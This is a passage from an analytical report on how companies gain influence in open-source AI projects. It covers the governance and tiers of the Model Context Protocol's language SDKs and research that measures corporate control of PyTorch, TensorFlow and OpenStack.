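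This is a good argument for neutral ownership, and it matches what the Ludwig maintainer told Osborne. It is a weaker defence of MCP, one of the foundation's own flagship projects. LF Projects holds the protocol's name, but that does not protect an engineer at Google who worries that the protocol might change to suit Anthropic's plans. That engineer has to rely on the leads' restraint and on the risk to Anthropic that other companies would leave together.

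Nalley cited MCP Apps, an extension for visual interfaces that OpenAI and Anthropic developed together, as evidence for the foundation. He wrote that MCP's move to neutral governance had made the extension possible. But MCP Apps launched on 26 January 2026, less than seven weeks after the donation, so the companies had probably started cooperating before the move. The donation may have made it easier to finish the work, or the companies' readiness to cooperate may have led to both the donation and the extension.

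For MCP, the critics are right about day-to-day decisions, since the same people have the same powers as before. But Anthropic did give up some control through the donation. Before it, Anthropic could have abandoned the shared project and used the name for its own product. Once LF Projects owns the trademark, Anthropic could still leave, but the name would stay with the remaining maintainers. The leads also need an outside body's approval to rewrite the rules. These limits matter most in a serious dispute, and companies deciding whether to build on a protocol have good reason to care about them.

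OpenAI's donation of Open Responses shows how much a company can gain even when it gives up ownership. OpenAI modelled the template on the interface it already uses to sell access to its models. As Deutscher points out, developers can therefore move software built for OpenAI's models to any other provider that adopts the template, and move it back just as easily. Competitors that adopt it get a chance to win OpenAI's customers, but they have to redesign their interfaces to match one that developers using OpenAI's models already know.

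## Companies that maintain a part: the language SDKs

A company can also gain a role in a project by maintaining one part of it. In MCP, the clearest examples are the ten official SDKs, each for a different programming language. Google, for instance, helps maintain the Go SDK, and Microsoft helps maintain the C# SDK.

### Why each language needs its own SDK

MCP's specification describes the messages an AI application and a server exchange, but a program needs code to send and interpret them. According to *MCP SDK*, a page from a Hugging Face course for developers, the SDKs format messages, manage connections and handle errors. To let an AI model check the weather, for example, a developer can write an ordinary function, add a line marking it as a tool, and leave the rest to the SDK.

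A Go program cannot easily use a library written in Python, so each language needs its own SDK. The SDK should also follow the language's conventions, or programmers will find it awkward. The people who develop a language or its main framework are well placed to write it.

The work continues after the first release. In July 2026, MCP dropped the handshake that had opened every connection, so the SDKs needed a new way to start an exchange while still supporting older programs. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026) schedules specification releases for March and September each year, starting in 2027. Each release will mean more work on every SDK that keeps up.

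Anthropic benefits when another company does some of this work, especially if that company knows the language better. The other company has its own reasons to do it. If a language has no good SDK, developers may choose a different language for AI projects. The PHP Foundation's *Announcing the Official PHP SDK for MCP* said the SDK would give developers an implementation they could trust and show people outside the PHP world that the language was ready for AI. A company may also need the SDK for its own software. Model Context Protocol's *modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk v1.0.0*, the release notes for the first stable Go SDK, reported that Google was already using the SDK.

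### The ten SDKs and their partners

MCP gives each SDK a public tier based on how complete and well maintained it is. Tier 1 is the highest. The tiers below come from Model Context Protocol's *SDKs* page as of 28 August 2026.

| SDK | Company or group behind it | Tier in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| C# | Microsoft | 1 |
| Go | Google and Anthropic | 1 |
| Python | Anthropic | 1 |
| TypeScript | Anthropic | 1 |
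| Rust | Anthropic and community contributors | 1 |
| Java | Spring AI (VMware) | 2 |
| Ruby | Began at Shopify; now four maintainers and the Ruby community | 2 |
| Kotlin | JetBrains | 3 |
| PHP | Symfony and the PHP Foundation | 3 |
| Swift | loopwork-ai | 3 |

The Ruby SDK has since risen to Tier 1, as Model Context Protocol announced on 30 October. The announcement lists six Tier 1 SDKs, and those for Java, Kotlin, PHP and Swift are not among them.

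In June 2026, Model Context Protocol's GitHub page described the C#, Go and Kotlin SDKs as maintained "in collaboration with" Microsoft, Google and JetBrains, the company that created Kotlin, respectively. In March 2025, Model Context Protocol had described Microsoft's role more strongly, calling the C# SDK "maintained by Microsoft".

The June page named no company for Python, TypeScript or Rust. Hugging Face's list, which dates from November 2025 or earlier, gives Anthropic for Python and TypeScript and "Anthropic/Community" for Rust. Felix Weinberger of Anthropic still leads the TypeScript SDK, and Rust's maintainers include Alex Hancock of Block. Hugging Face's list is also the main evidence for Java and Swift. For Java, it gives Spring AI, VMware's framework for building AI applications in that language. For Swift, it gives only the GitHub name loopwork-ai.

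Shopify's role in the Ruby SDK has become less clear. Model Context Protocol (2026) confirmed that the SDK began at Shopify and named its maintainers as Topher Bullock, Koichi Ito, Ateş Göral and Jonathan Hefner, without giving their employers. The repository's description used to include "Maintained in collaboration with Shopify". In *[Doc] Acknowledge Shopify in the initial release* (koic, 2026), Ito argued that this was no longer accurate, because MCP now had formal governance and a steering group of all the maintainers was responsible for the work. He suggested crediting Shopify in the project's history instead. By April, the description on Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source projects, no longer mentioned the company.

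Ito also noticed that Bullock was the only one of the four who owned the SDK's package on RubyGems.org. He asked Bullock to add the other three so that they could respond quickly to problems, and asked again three weeks later. The project had changed its public description before settling who could publish the software.

### The agreement between Google and Anthropic

Google and Anthropic sell competing AI models, Gemini and Claude, so their rules for the Go SDK also had to settle who could merge changes. The first version of the Model Context Protocol's *Contributing to the Go MCP SDK*, from 2025, gave merge rights only to "approvers" from Anthropic and Google's Go team, which develops the language.

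Anyone could propose a change to the SDK's interface, meaning the functions that other programmers use. Each proposal had to stay open for at least a week before a maintainer accepted or declined it. The approvers were also supposed to hold regular meetings that anyone could join, and to publish recordings and notes. The rules didn't require both companies to agree, so a Google engineer could have accepted a colleague's proposal without approval from anyone at Anthropic.

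The approvers also formed a committee under an antitrust policy that the companies had drafted with lawyers. Antitrust law prohibits competitors from fixing prices or dividing up customers, and regular meetings between their employees can attract suspicion even if the subject is software. The policy therefore limited who took part and what they discussed.

Participants were generally supposed to be technical staff who worked directly on the SDK. They should not be key decision-makers on their company's AI strategy, sales, marketing or pricing. They could discuss the SDK's design, bugs and documentation, but not the price of Claude or Gemini, sales figures, customers, hiring, or product plans beyond the SDK. The rules also covered side conversations and group chats. Each meeting had to begin with a reminder of the policy, and each company had to name a legal contact.

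If people followed these rules, companies would have learned few commercial secrets through the committee. For example, a Google engineer would not have learned there when Anthropic planned to release its next model, and a Google executive who could use that information would not have been present. According to the policy, however, day-to-day compliance depended mostly on the participants.

Under the founding document, the approvers could later add approvers from the community who had a record of strong contributions, if the SDK fell behind the specification or the process was not open enough. The two companies that held the merge rights would therefore decide when to share them.

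By October 2026, the rules had changed less than this suggests. Model Context Protocol still named the Go team and Anthropic as the approvers, now also called the Working Group. The page still described this as the initial arrangement and referred readers to an "Ongoing Evaluation" section for how it might change, but that section was gone, along with the criteria for adding approvers. This may be an editing mistake. The page also still had a 2025 note to decide how to keep track of the public meetings.

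The Go SDK no longer has its own antitrust policy. Model Context Protocol's *Antitrust Policy* (2025), which took effect in September 2025, now covers it along with the rest of the project. This policy also bans discussion of prices, customers, market shares and companies' product plans. But it opens technical participation to everyone, including people who set their company's AI strategy, and does not mention hiring or wages. A large project would struggle to check every participant's job, but the change removed the stricter of the two safeguards against sharing commercial information.

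MCP's Core Maintainers and Lead Maintainers can overrule Google's engineers on the SDK, as they can overrule the maintainers of any other part of MCP, but the SDK's own rules do not mention this.

### How PHP's competing projects joined forces

The Go team wrote a new library for its SDK even though Go programmers could already use mcp-go, a popular community library. The team's *Go SDK Design* gives one technical reason: the team already had well-tested code for exchanging messages in gopls, its tool for giving text editors information about Go programs.

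Symfony, the team behind a popular PHP web framework, had an unfinished MCP library, and a separate community project called PHP-MCP had several packages. According to Symfony, the two worked together on the official PHP SDK in an initiative led by the PHP Foundation, a non-profit that supports the language, together with Anthropic's MCP team. Symfony became the lead maintainer and agreed to retire its library. Kyrian Obikwelu, who had developed PHP-MCP, joined as a maintainer.

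Symfony gained the leading role without competing with PHP-MCP for users, and Obikwelu gained a say in the official SDK. The mcp-go developers could submit changes to Google and Anthropic's SDK, but under the founding rules they could not merge them. The Go team, however, had full freedom over the design and did not have to reconcile two existing libraries.

Personal connections may have helped PHP get an official SDK. Symfony credits the initiative to Roman Pronskiy of the PHP Foundation and to Soria Parra, who had contributed to PHP for years and managed the release of two versions.

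### Who decides what

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) now has a standard division of authority over its SDKs. Under the charter it adopted for its SDK Working Group in April 2026, the maintainers of every official SDK are members of the group.

| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| An SDK's releases, version numbers and interface | That SDK's maintainers |
| Design advice for all SDKs | The SDK Working Group, but maintainers need not follow it |
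| An SDK's tier | The SDK Working Group, by consensus |
| Adding or retiring an official SDK | The SDK Working Group, then the Core Maintainers |
| Changing the requirements for each tier | The SDK Working Group, then the Core Maintainers |

JetBrains' engineers can therefore redesign the Kotlin SDK's interface without asking Microsoft or Google, although the Core Maintainers could still overrule them. The engineers cannot promote the SDK to Tier 1 on their own. The group has no authority over the specification. Its members implement changes that the Core Maintainers have accepted and report passages they find ambiguous.

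Some people can merge changes to an SDK without having a say in these decisions. The TypeScript SDK has a team of "collaborators" who have write access but not administrator rights or maintainer privileges (Antanavicius, 2026, *chore*). A company could have an engineer on such a team but no member in the SDK Working Group.

The maintainers in the group grade one another's SDKs, and the charter does not require them to stand aside when the group considers their own. If consensus means that nobody objects, an SDK's maintainers could block its demotion. But they would have to do so openly, because the group must publish its decisions with reasons, and the most important evidence comes from automated tests.

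Anthropic's employees have considerable influence over the grading. Weinberger leads the group, with no fixed term, and helped write the tier system. In *feat* (felixweinberger, 2026), he added a program that checks an SDK against the requirements and instructions for assessing one with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. When Ruby applied for Tier 1, Weinberger and Paul Carleton independently verified the evidence, and Den Delimarsky did the final review. All three work for Anthropic or did earlier in 2026.

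They approved an SDK that began at another company, so the case shows no sign of favouritism. It would be harder to stay impartial when deciding whether to demote an SDK that Anthropic maintains. Anyone can run the same tests on those SDKs, though, so a failure would be difficult to hide.

### What the tiers measure

In *SDKs Tiering System*, Harper and Weinberger (2025) proposed the grades because users could not easily tell which features an SDK supported or how quickly its maintainers would fix a security problem. They rejected a simple list of features because it would not show how committed the maintainers were, and they hoped the tiers would encourage "healthy competition" between SDKs. They planned to assign the first tiers in November 2025, but Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiering System* gives 23 February 2026 as the date of publication, a month after the tests became available.

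These are the main requirements in Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tiers*, as of November 2026.

| Requirement | Tier 1 | Tier 2 | Tier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests of whether the SDK follows the specification | 100% passed | 80% passed | No minimum |
| Support for a new version of the specification | Before its release | Within 6 months | No deadline |
| Sorting new issues | Within 2 business days | Within a month | No deadline |
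| Fixing critical bugs | Within 7 days | Within 2 weeks | No deadline |
| Stable release | Required, with clear version numbering | At least one | Not required |
| Documentation | Examples for every feature | Core features | No minimum |

Tier 1 and Tier 2 SDKs also need a published roadmap and a policy for updating the software they depend on. To move an SDK up a tier, its maintainers assess it themselves, publish the evidence in an issue, pass the tests on the latest stable release, and ask the SDK Working Group for approval.

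The group can also demote an SDK, but no demotion is automatic. A Tier 1 SDK may drop to Tier 2 if it fails any test continuously for four weeks, and a Tier 2 SDK may drop to Tier 3 if more than 20% of its tests fail for that long. The group may also demote an SDK if its issues go unaddressed for two months.

The tests don't cover experimental features or extensions, so a Tier 1 SDK does not have to support MCP Apps, for example. Tests whose correctness is in dispute don't count toward the score. This is fair to maintainers who find a mistake in a test, but it means an SDK can get a perfect score without passing every test.

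The time limits are easier to meet than they look. Sorting an issue means labelling it and deciding whether it is valid, but only the time until the first label counts. For critical bugs, the seven days start when the maintainers themselves apply the "P0" label, which is for serious security flaws and failures of basic functions, so a slow diagnosis before then does not count.

Work can pile up even in a Tier 1 SDK. In May 2026, the Python SDK had 224 open issues and 166 open pull requests, 105 of which had waited more than 24 hours for a review, according to *All Repositories*, part of a public tracker of MCP's repositories. It had no critical bug older than seven days, as Tier 1 requires. But the tiers set no deadline for bugs of the next level of severity, and 50 of those had been open for more than 90 days.

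### PHP's audit in August 2026

The PHP SDK is in Tier 3 even though it works well for many of its users. Model Context Protocol's *SDK Tier Target (SEP-1730)* reports that in an audit on 19 August 2026, the SDK passed all 67 tests for servers but only 10 of 50 for clients, the programs that connect to servers. Tier 2 requires 80%, or 40 of the 50.

Authorisation caused almost all the failures. It was the subject of 39 of the 50 client tests, mainly through OAuth, a standard way for a user to let one program act for them in another without sharing a password. PHP failed 38 of these and two others. Fixing only the two others would raise the client score to 12 out of 50, so PHP needs to fix at least 28 of the authorisation failures to reach 80%. Combining the server and client scores would have given 77 out of 117, or 66%, which is also too low.

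The PHP SDK also had no stable release. Its latest version was 0.7.1, and Tier 2 requires at least one version marked as ready for production, such as 1.0.0. The SDK would therefore have stayed in Tier 3 even with a perfect score.

The results match the maintainers' decision to build server support first. When Model Context Protocol announced the PHP SDK, the SDK could only build servers, and client support was to follow. That order was reasonable because PHP mostly runs on web servers, and Harper and Weinberger noted that the vast majority of developers who use an MCP SDK are building servers. The maintainers had also listed every failing test in advance as a known gap. For someone offering an existing PHP website's data to AI models, "Tier 3" makes the SDK look less capable than it is, although the lack of a stable release is still a reason for caution.

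An SDK's tier can change quickly. In March 2026 the Ruby SDK was in Tier 3. It had passed 25 of 30 server tests, and nobody had tested it as a client. It reached Tier 2 in July. By August it passed all 67 server tests and all 50 client tests, and the SDK Working Group confirmed it in Tier 1 in September. Its documentation went from covering 22 of 48 features to covering 46. The other two belonged to an outdated way of sending messages that the maintainers had deliberately left out.

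### Do company sponsors maintain SDKs better?

A company sponsor can pay for maintenance, but that does not guarantee an SDK a high tier. In August 2026, the Kotlin SDK was in Tier 3 even though JetBrains, which created the language, helps to maintain it. The Rust SDK was in Tier 1, although no single company was responsible for it.

Sponsorship might still improve an SDK's chances of reaching Tier 1. Six of the ten SDKs have a large company as their main partner: Python and TypeScript (Anthropic), C# (Microsoft), Go (Google), Java (VMware) and Kotlin (JetBrains). Four of those six were in Tier 1 in August, compared with one of the other four.

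But if the five Tier 1 grades had been assigned to the ten SDKs at random, a result at least this favourable to sponsors would occur 26% of the time. Of the 252 ways to choose five SDKs out of ten, 66 include at least four with a sponsor.

The answer also depends on which SDKs count as sponsored. Rust could count because engineers from Anthropic and Block have worked on it, and PHP could count because of Symfony. The table shows the calculation repeated with each of these changes, and then with Ruby's promotion to Tier 1.

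| Case | Sponsored SDKs in Tier 1 | Other SDKs in Tier 1 | Probability of a result this favourable by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| August tiers | 4 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 26% |
| August tiers, Rust counted as sponsored | 5 of 7 | 0 of 3 | 8% |
| August tiers, PHP counted as sponsored | 4 of 7 | 1 of 3 | 50% |
| After Ruby's promotion | 4 of 6 | 2 of 4 | 55% |

Moving one SDK to the other group changes the probability from 26% to either 8% or 50%, and one promotion raises it to 55%. Ten SDKs are too few to show whether sponsorship helps.

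Comparing more SDKs would not solve every problem. Popular languages attract both company sponsors and volunteers, so their SDKs might do well without the sponsors. Python and TypeScript also had a head start because MCP launched with SDKs for them. It is also unclear from the partnerships how much labour each company provides. JetBrains might have one person working on the Kotlin SDK occasionally, while Microsoft might have a full-time team for C#. A useful comparison would need the number of paid hours, ideally before and after a sponsor joined or left.

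A company may also have good reasons not to aim for Tier 1. Kotlin programs can use Java libraries, so some Kotlin developers can manage with the Java SDK, and JetBrains may have put its engineers on more urgent work.

The number of open issues relative to GitHub stars gives a similarly mixed picture. On MCP's GitHub page in June 2026, the Kotlin SDK had 71 open issues and about 1,400 stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. That is 51 open issues per thousand stars, compared with 31 for C#, 10 for Rust and 6 for Go. Go and Kotlin, which both have a large company behind them, were at opposite ends of this range, while Rust did better than C#. But stars are only a rough guide to how many people use an SDK, and a project can keep its count of open issues low by closing them without fixing anything.

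### What a company gets for the work

Maintaining an SDK helps a company's engineers understand changes to MCP before most other developers do. The maintainers of the four SDKs then in Tier 1 published test versions for the July 2026 specification on 29 June (Model Context Protocol, *Beta SDKs for the 2026-07-28 MCP Spec Release Candidate Are Here*, 2026), so they must have started on the changes earlier.

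The new release cycle gives them a regular schedule. The Core Maintainers stop accepting new features two and a half months before a release, and the test versions of Tier 1 SDKs are due a month later. The proposals are public, so their advantage is more in preparation than in secret information. An engineer who has implemented a proposal will usually understand it better than someone who has only read it.

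An SDK's maintainers can influence the specification mostly by finding mistakes in it. People writing an SDK are likely to discover where the text is unclear, and the Core Maintainers still accept corrections and clarifications for six weeks after the deadline for new features. In the final month, only critical fixes can go in, and they need a vote of all the Core Maintainers.

SDK maintainers cannot delay a change to the specification by refusing to implement it. If an SDK is late, MCP will note the gap and release the specification on time. Otherwise, Google might have been able to delay a change it disliked by withholding support from the Go SDK. Google's engineers could still leave the feature out, but the SDK would then risk losing its Tier 1 grade.

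Their control over the SDK can matter more. After the July changes, developers who upgraded the Python or C# SDK got support for the new version of the protocol automatically. With the TypeScript and Go SDKs, developers had to turn on the new version before a server would use it over HTTP. Developers often keep the default settings, so these defaults probably affect how quickly a new version spreads. Setting them did not require approval from the SDK Working Group.

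This kind of influence depends on how many people use the SDK. Over 30 days in May 2026, the tracker recorded about 191 million downloads of the Python SDK and 143 million of the TypeScript SDK, compared with 731,000 for C#. Many downloads come from automated systems, so the counts do not correspond to users, but the difference is still very large. Anthropic has shared much of the work on other languages but remains the main company behind the two most popular SDKs, so a default that its engineers choose for Python will affect far more software than one that Microsoft's engineers choose for C#.

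Running an SDK can also help an engineer become a Maintainer and later a Core Maintainer. But so far, the companies that run SDKs only partly overlap with those that have Core Maintainers. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have both. JetBrains, VMware and Symfony have an SDK but no known Core Maintainer, while AWS and OpenAI each have a Core Maintainer but are not the main partner for any SDK. In November 2026, Model Context Protocol made Luca Chang, who was at AWS in March, one of three people managing the next specification release. He earned the role by helping to write a proposal for long-running tasks and leading a working group. A company that mainly wants to shape the protocol may do better to pay for that kind of work than for an SDK.

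The duties of maintaining an SDK are more certain than the influence. For Tier 1, a company's engineers have to sort issues within two business days, fix critical bugs within a week, and support each new version before its release, including changes they argued against. If they fall behind, their SDK can publicly lose its grade. For JetBrains or Symfony, whose business depends on people continuing to use Kotlin or PHP, a working SDK may be worth that effort even if it never brings them a vote on the specification.

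## Measuring how much influence a company has

The work a company does on an open-source project can be a poor guide to how much it decides. JetBrains, for example, helps maintain an SDK for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) but has no known vote on the specification. Researchers mostly measure the work, because every change leaves a public record of who made it and when.

### Commits, lines, people and links

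A commit is a set of changes that one author records together. A company's share of commits is easy to calculate, but a commit can correct a typo or add a whole feature, and some programmers split the same work into more commits than others. A company's share of lines of code takes the size of the changes into account. Some researchers count net lines (lines added minus lines deleted), so an engineer who replaces 1,000 lines of clumsy code with 200 good ones scores minus 800.

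The share of maintainers who work for a company is a closer measure of its control, because maintainers can usually accept changes. But this measure gives documentation maintainers the same weight as maintainers of the core code.

Network measures describe which companies work together. Two companies are linked if, for example, their employees changed the same file for the same release. A company's degree is the number of other companies it is linked to. Its betweenness is how often it lies on the shortest path between two others. A company with high betweenness may act as a broker between companies that do not work together directly.

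Suppose five companies contribute to a project. Ash, Beech and Cherry all work with one another, Cherry also works with Dogwood, and Dogwood also works with Elm.

| Company | Degree | Pairs of other companies it lies between |
|---|---|---|
| Ash | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 0 of 6 (0) |
| Beech | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 0 of 6 (0) |
| Cherry | 3 of 4 (0.75) | 4 of 6 (0.67) |
| Dogwood | 2 of 4 (0.50) | 3 of 6 (0.50) |
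| Elm | 1 of 4 (0.25) | 0 of 6 (0) |

Ash and Dogwood have the same degree, but Dogwood has a much higher betweenness because Elm can reach the other companies only through Dogwood. A high betweenness doesn't mean that Dogwood decides anything, since its staff might only correct spelling mistakes in everybody's files.

### Three projects under company control

*Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-Hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne, Ye and colleagues, 2024) applied these measures to PyTorch, TensorFlow and Transformers, Hugging Face's library for downloading and adapting AI models. The study covered each project from its first commit to 12 September 2022, when Meta donated PyTorch to the Linux Foundation, so its results don't cover the period since then.

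To find out who employed each contributor, the researchers merged duplicate accounts, removed bots and looked at the email address on each commit. The addresses showed the affiliation of 37% of contributors to PyTorch, 49% to TensorFlow and only 9% to Transformers. For the others, the researchers checked GitHub profiles and searched the internet, which took up to ten minutes per person. They left out anyone with fewer than five commits.

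| Measure | Meta in PyTorch | Google in TensorFlow | Hugging Face in Transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits | 84% | 85% | 91% |
| Share of net lines | 84% | 34% | 94% |
| Share of contributors | 61% | 48% | 32% |
| Degree | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Betweenness | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.39 |

The shares of commits and lines leave out volunteers and people whose employers the researchers could not identify. These people made about 7% of PyTorch's commits, 14% of TensorFlow's and 11% of Transformers'. Including them would reduce the three companies' shares of commits to roughly 78%, 73% and 81%.

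Google's low share of lines is the most surprising figure. Nvidia and Intel each made 3% of TensorFlow's commits but wrote 15% and 12% of its net lines. Google's engineers may have made many small fixes or deleted old code, while the chip makers added large blocks of new code for their hardware. Removing bots from the count may also have lowered Google's share. Bots had made 28% of TensorFlow's commits, compared with 2% of PyTorch's, and if some were copying code from Google's internal repository, Google's total is too low.

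Quansight made the second-most commits to PyTorch after Meta, with 5%, but Meta was paying it for the work. A developer told Osborne and colleagues that Quansight's engineers mostly chose their own tasks, though small teams sometimes took direction from a lead engineer at Meta. If Meta paid for all of Quansight's work on PyTorch, it paid for 89% of the commits that companies made.

The three projects differed more in who worked with whom. In PyTorch and TensorFlow, outside companies often changed the same files as each other, while in Transformers they mostly changed the same files as Hugging Face. On a scale from 0 to 1 for how strongly a network centres on a single company, Transformers scored 0.80 in 2022, compared with 0.50 for TensorFlow and 0.44 for PyTorch.

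The betweenness scores, which are meant to show how much a company connects the others, are harder to interpret. Intel scored 0.35 in PyTorch and Meta only 0.02, even though Meta had links with 98% of the other companies and Intel with 65%. Meta could connect almost any two companies in two steps, so Intel could not have scored much higher than Meta if the calculation had counted only steps.

The most likely explanation is that the calculation also used the number of lines that companies had changed in shared files. NetworkX, the software Osborne and colleagues cite, treats weights like these as distances when it calculates betweenness. Companies that wrote a lot of code together would then count as far apart, and the shortest routes would avoid Meta because it wrote so much. Meta's low score is therefore not good evidence that it was a minor broker. The finding that Transformers has a hub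 does not depend on this score.

### PyTorch before and after its move to a foundation

In *Igniting Innovation*, Yue and Nagle (2025) examined whether other companies contributed more to PyTorch after Meta gave up ownership of it. They expected chip makers to respond most, because a chip maker has to write special code to make PyTorch run well on its chips, and that investment could lose its value if Meta later dropped support for them. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Companies that only use PyTorch face less of this risk because they depend on the same basic functions as everyone else.

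Yue and Nagle collected the commits to all of PyTorch's repositories from April 2020 to September 2023. They identified 4,138 contributors, of whom 1,402 worked for Meta, 265 for chip makers and 304 for other companies. The remaining 2,167 had no known company, although some probably had employers and used private email addresses.

The researchers compared three periods: the two years before April 2022, a six-month transition during which Meta privately told some companies about the plan, and the year after the announcement. The table shows the chance that a contributor made at least one commit in a given month, calculated from the researchers' estimates. Everyone who contributed at any point in the study counts in all three periods, so a group's rate rises when new people start contributing.

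| Contributor's employer | Before | Transition | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12.1% | 15.8% | 12.4% |
| Chip makers | 9.9% | 18.0% | 20.2% |
| Other companies | 12.0% | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| No known company | 3.6% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Yue and Nagle used difference-in-differences to separate the effect of the move from general trends. This method compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. Chip makers' rate rose by 10.2 percentage points while other companies' rate fell by 1.3, a difference of 11.5 points. The method assumes that the two groups would have followed the same trend without the move.

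The chip makers' increase was statistically significant compared with both other companies and people with no known company. Yue and Nagle put the increase at 47%, but their formula divides by the later rate instead of the earlier one. By their estimates, the rate roughly doubled. They put the increase for all outside companies together at about 26%, but correcting the same error makes it about 35%. That increase was not statistically significant in the year after the announcement, because the companies that use PyTorch did not contribute more.

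Meta became more active during the transition and then returned to about its earlier level. Osborne, citing a 2024 version of Yue and Nagle's study, reported that Meta's contributions had "decreased significantly". In the 2025 version, the decrease is not significant in the main analysis, but it becomes significant if the earlier period starts in April 2021 instead of April 2020. Meta's activity had been growing before the move, so the result depends on how far back the comparison goes. Yue and Nagle found little or no lasting increase in the project's activity.

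A seat on the foundation's board does not explain why chip makers contributed more. The monthly rate rose by about 15 percentage points at chip makers without a seat on the first board and by about 5.5 points at those with one. NVIDIA had a seat, and its contributions fell. Yue and Nagle suggest that NVIDIA had already secured good support for its chips and had less to gain from a change in control.

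### Did the move cause the increase?

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months after Meta's announcement, and the surge of interest in AI might have led chip makers to contribute more anyway. Yue and Nagle therefore made the same comparison for TensorFlow, which Google still controlled. Chip makers' activity there did not rise relative to other companies', which makes a general AI boom a less likely explanation.

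Yue and Nagle's study does not rule out a shift from TensorFlow to PyTorch. If a chip maker's customers were switching to PyTorch, the company had reason to assign more engineers to it regardless of who controlled the project. Yue and Nagle reply that very few individuals moved from one project to the other, but a company can move its spending to PyTorch without reassigning its TensorFlow contributors.

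The evidence is also weaker for the code that the foundation took over. The Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that it had taken technical control of only the main repository, not the more than 70 others in PyTorch's GitHub organisation. In the comparison with TensorFlow, the chip makers' extra increase was 9.8 percentage points across all the repositories but 6.3 in the main one, where it was only weakly significant. Nearly all of Google's commits went to a separate repository for running PyTorch on Google's chips. Yue and Nagle argue that companies saw the move as applying to the whole project, which is plausible but hard to check.

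Yue and Nagle interpret PyTorch's change of ownership as a transfer of control from Meta to several companies. But Meta announced at the time that PyTorch's code and its separate technical governance would not change. If the new ownership encouraged chip makers, it was probably because PyTorch now had a neutral owner and a board where they could raise concerns.

The move affected all PyTorch contributors at once, so Yue and Nagle had no unaffected group within the project to compare them with. Anything else that made PyTorch more attractive to chip makers in 2022 could look like an effect of the move. The study is good evidence that chip makers became more active and some evidence that the move was a reason, but it does not show how much control Meta lost.

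### OpenStack and the effects of dominance

Much of the earlier research on company influence concerns OpenStack, a collection of open-source programs for running cloud data centres. OpenStack also belongs to a foundation, but *Companies' Participation in OSS Development* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) found that about 10% of the companies involved made 80% of the commits.

This concentration can change as a project grows. *Lessons Learned from Applying Social Network Analysis* (Teixeira, Robles and González-Barahona, 2015) found that the ten leading companies became less important in Nova, one of OpenStack's main programs, as more developers joined. One newcomer, Mirantis, went from one developer to 17 within months of raising money from investors.

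A company's low share of a large project can also hide its dominance in parts of that project. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (Zhang, Stol and colleagues, 2022) found evidence that one company dominated in more than 73% of the individual repositories studied. MCP's SDKs could show a similar pattern, because different companies maintain the SDKs for different languages.

Zhang, Stol and colleagues also found that dominated projects were less likely to survive. But dominance may be a symptom of decline as well as a cause. One of the five patterns they identified is "Last remaining", which presumably means the other companies had left. In that case, the remaining company's share would rise to 100% even if it did no more work than before.

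*Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reported that fewer volunteers joined projects as companies became more involved, but that companies which acted as collaborators could attract more volunteers.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

No one seems to have published each employer's share of commits to PyTorch, vLLM or MCP for 2025 or 2026. The most recent overall figure for PyTorch is from Yue and Nagle, who found that Meta made 71% of the commits to all PyTorch repositories up to 2024. Osborne and colleagues found 84%, but they excluded people with no known company. The same exclusion would raise Yue and Nagle's figure to 80%. The remaining difference could come from Yue and Nagle's later period, the additional repositories they covered or the way the researchers identified employers.

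Newer information on PyTorch and vLLM mostly shows how many organisations take part. Futurum Group's *PyTorch Foundation Deepens Chinese AI Ecosystem Ties* reports that more than 250 Chinese organisations contribute to the foundation's projects, including PyTorch and vLLM. This count may treat an organisation that fixed one bug the same as one with a full-time team.

In May 2026, MCP's specification, test suite and three of its SDKs had a total of 252 active contributors over 30 days. This total is the sum of the figures for the five repositories, so it probably counts some people more than once. The figures don't show who employed the contributors, so calculating Anthropic's share would require identifying each person's employer, as the researchers did for PyTorch.

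### What distorts the counts

Counting PyTorch contributions by email address alone would make other companies look less active relative to Meta than they are, because outside companies' employees use private addresses more often. Yue and Nagle found that, among contributors with a known employer, about 15% of the addresses Meta employees used were generic, such as Gmail, compared with about 31% for chip makers and 37% for other employers.

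Job changes can distort the figures in either direction. Yue and Nagle counted anyone who had ever worked for Meta as a Meta employee throughout the study. Osborne and colleagues tried to identify the employer at the time of each commit, which is more accurate but takes longer. For MCP, the simpler method would credit Anthropic with the work Den Delimarsky did while he was at Microsoft.

Automatic copying between internal and public repositories can hide who wrote the code. If a company develops software internally and publishes it in batches, a month's work by ten engineers could appear as one commit by a bot. Researchers who remove the bot from their data lose that work altogether.

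AI coding agents make commits a worse measure of labour, because one engineer with several agents can submit much more code than before. They can also cause work to be credited to the wrong company. If an agent signs its commits with its maker's email address, a count by email address could credit Anthropic with code that a Google engineer asked Claude to write. Both PyTorch studies end by September 2023, before these agents became common.

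Some important contributions do not appear as commits. The PyTorch Foundation says that Meta, AWS, AMD, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA contribute engineering work, hardware or expertise to the systems that test PyTorch. A chip maker that provided the only machines for testing its chips could strongly affect which problems developers noticed, even if its engineers rarely changed the code.

### Separating work from control

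Even an accurate count of commits would not show who decides which changes are accepted, because the people who write most of the code may need approval from another company's employees. In MCP, for example, a Lead Maintainer could veto a change without having written any code that year.

A company can also gain influence by talking to the people who make a project's decisions. A developer who had worked on optimizing PyTorch for a company's chips told Osborne and colleagues about private meetings with Meta every two weeks. If a bug in AMD's code slowed the team's work, the team would ask Meta to keep AMD's changes within AMD's own part of the code. The request might have affected AMD's engineers for months, but it would not have appeared in a count of commits or a network of shared files.

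Counting commits can understate a company's influence, because some of the most important decisions require very little code. A licence change can be a single commit, which counts the same as a corrected typo. Hugging Face changed the licence of text-generation-inference, its software for running language models, to a more restrictive one without consulting outside contributors. A developer told Osborne and colleagues that several companies responded by forking the project.

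Better evidence of control would combine the measures below.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Who does the work? | Commits and lines by employer, with contractors counted under the company that pays them |
| Who lets changes in? | The share of merged changes that each company's employees approved |
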